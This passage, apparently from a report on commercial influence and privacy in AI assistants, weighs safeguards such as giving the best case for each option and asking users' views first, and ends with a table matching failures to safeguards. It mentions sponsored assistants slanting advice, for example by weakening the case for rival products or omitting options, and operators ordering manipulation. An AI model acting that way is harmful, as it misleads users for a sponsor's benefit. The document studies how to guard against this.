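One possible safeguard is for an assistant to give the best case for each option. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, a one-sided assistant moved people's views further than one that presented both sides, which is some evidence for this approach. However, the balanced assistant had no sponsor. A sponsored assistant might write a weak case for a rival product, much as the models in the e-book experiment described rival books flatly, or it might leave the blood test off the list of options.

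Asking users for their view before advising them might help by giving them something to compare the advice with. The evidence from the farming experiment is indirect and not encouraging, since analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed. The researchers did not randomly assign who took a side first, so a proper test would randomly vary whether the agent asks. Asking also reduces users' privacy, because it gives the assistant one more preference to store.

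### Matching safeguards to failures

Labels and the instruction not to presuppose personal attributes appear here because they address failures that the other safeguards leave open.

| Failure | Safeguard | Who must act | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A message gives away more than the user meant | Rewriting on the user's device | Toolmakers and users | Clues that the request needs |
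| Clues add up over time | Short retention, sensitive data kept out of memory | The company | Inferences within one conversation |
| The assistant's replies draw out more | An instruction not to presuppose attributes | The company | What users volunteer |
| A wrong or unwelcome inference persists | Profile displays, complete deletion | The company | Anything the display omits |
| A sponsor influences the answer | No sponsor data in the recommendation model, published prompts, audits | The company, operators and auditors | Accidental bias from training |
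| The user doesn't know that somebody paid | Labels | The company and operators | One-sided wording, which labels barely weakened |
| An operator orders manipulation | Developers' rules and tests before release | The model's developer | Mild promotion that looks like customisation |
| The answer contains false claims | An instruction to be accurate | The developer or operator | True but selective advice |
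| The answer omits good alternatives | The best case for each option | The developer or operator | Options missing from the list |
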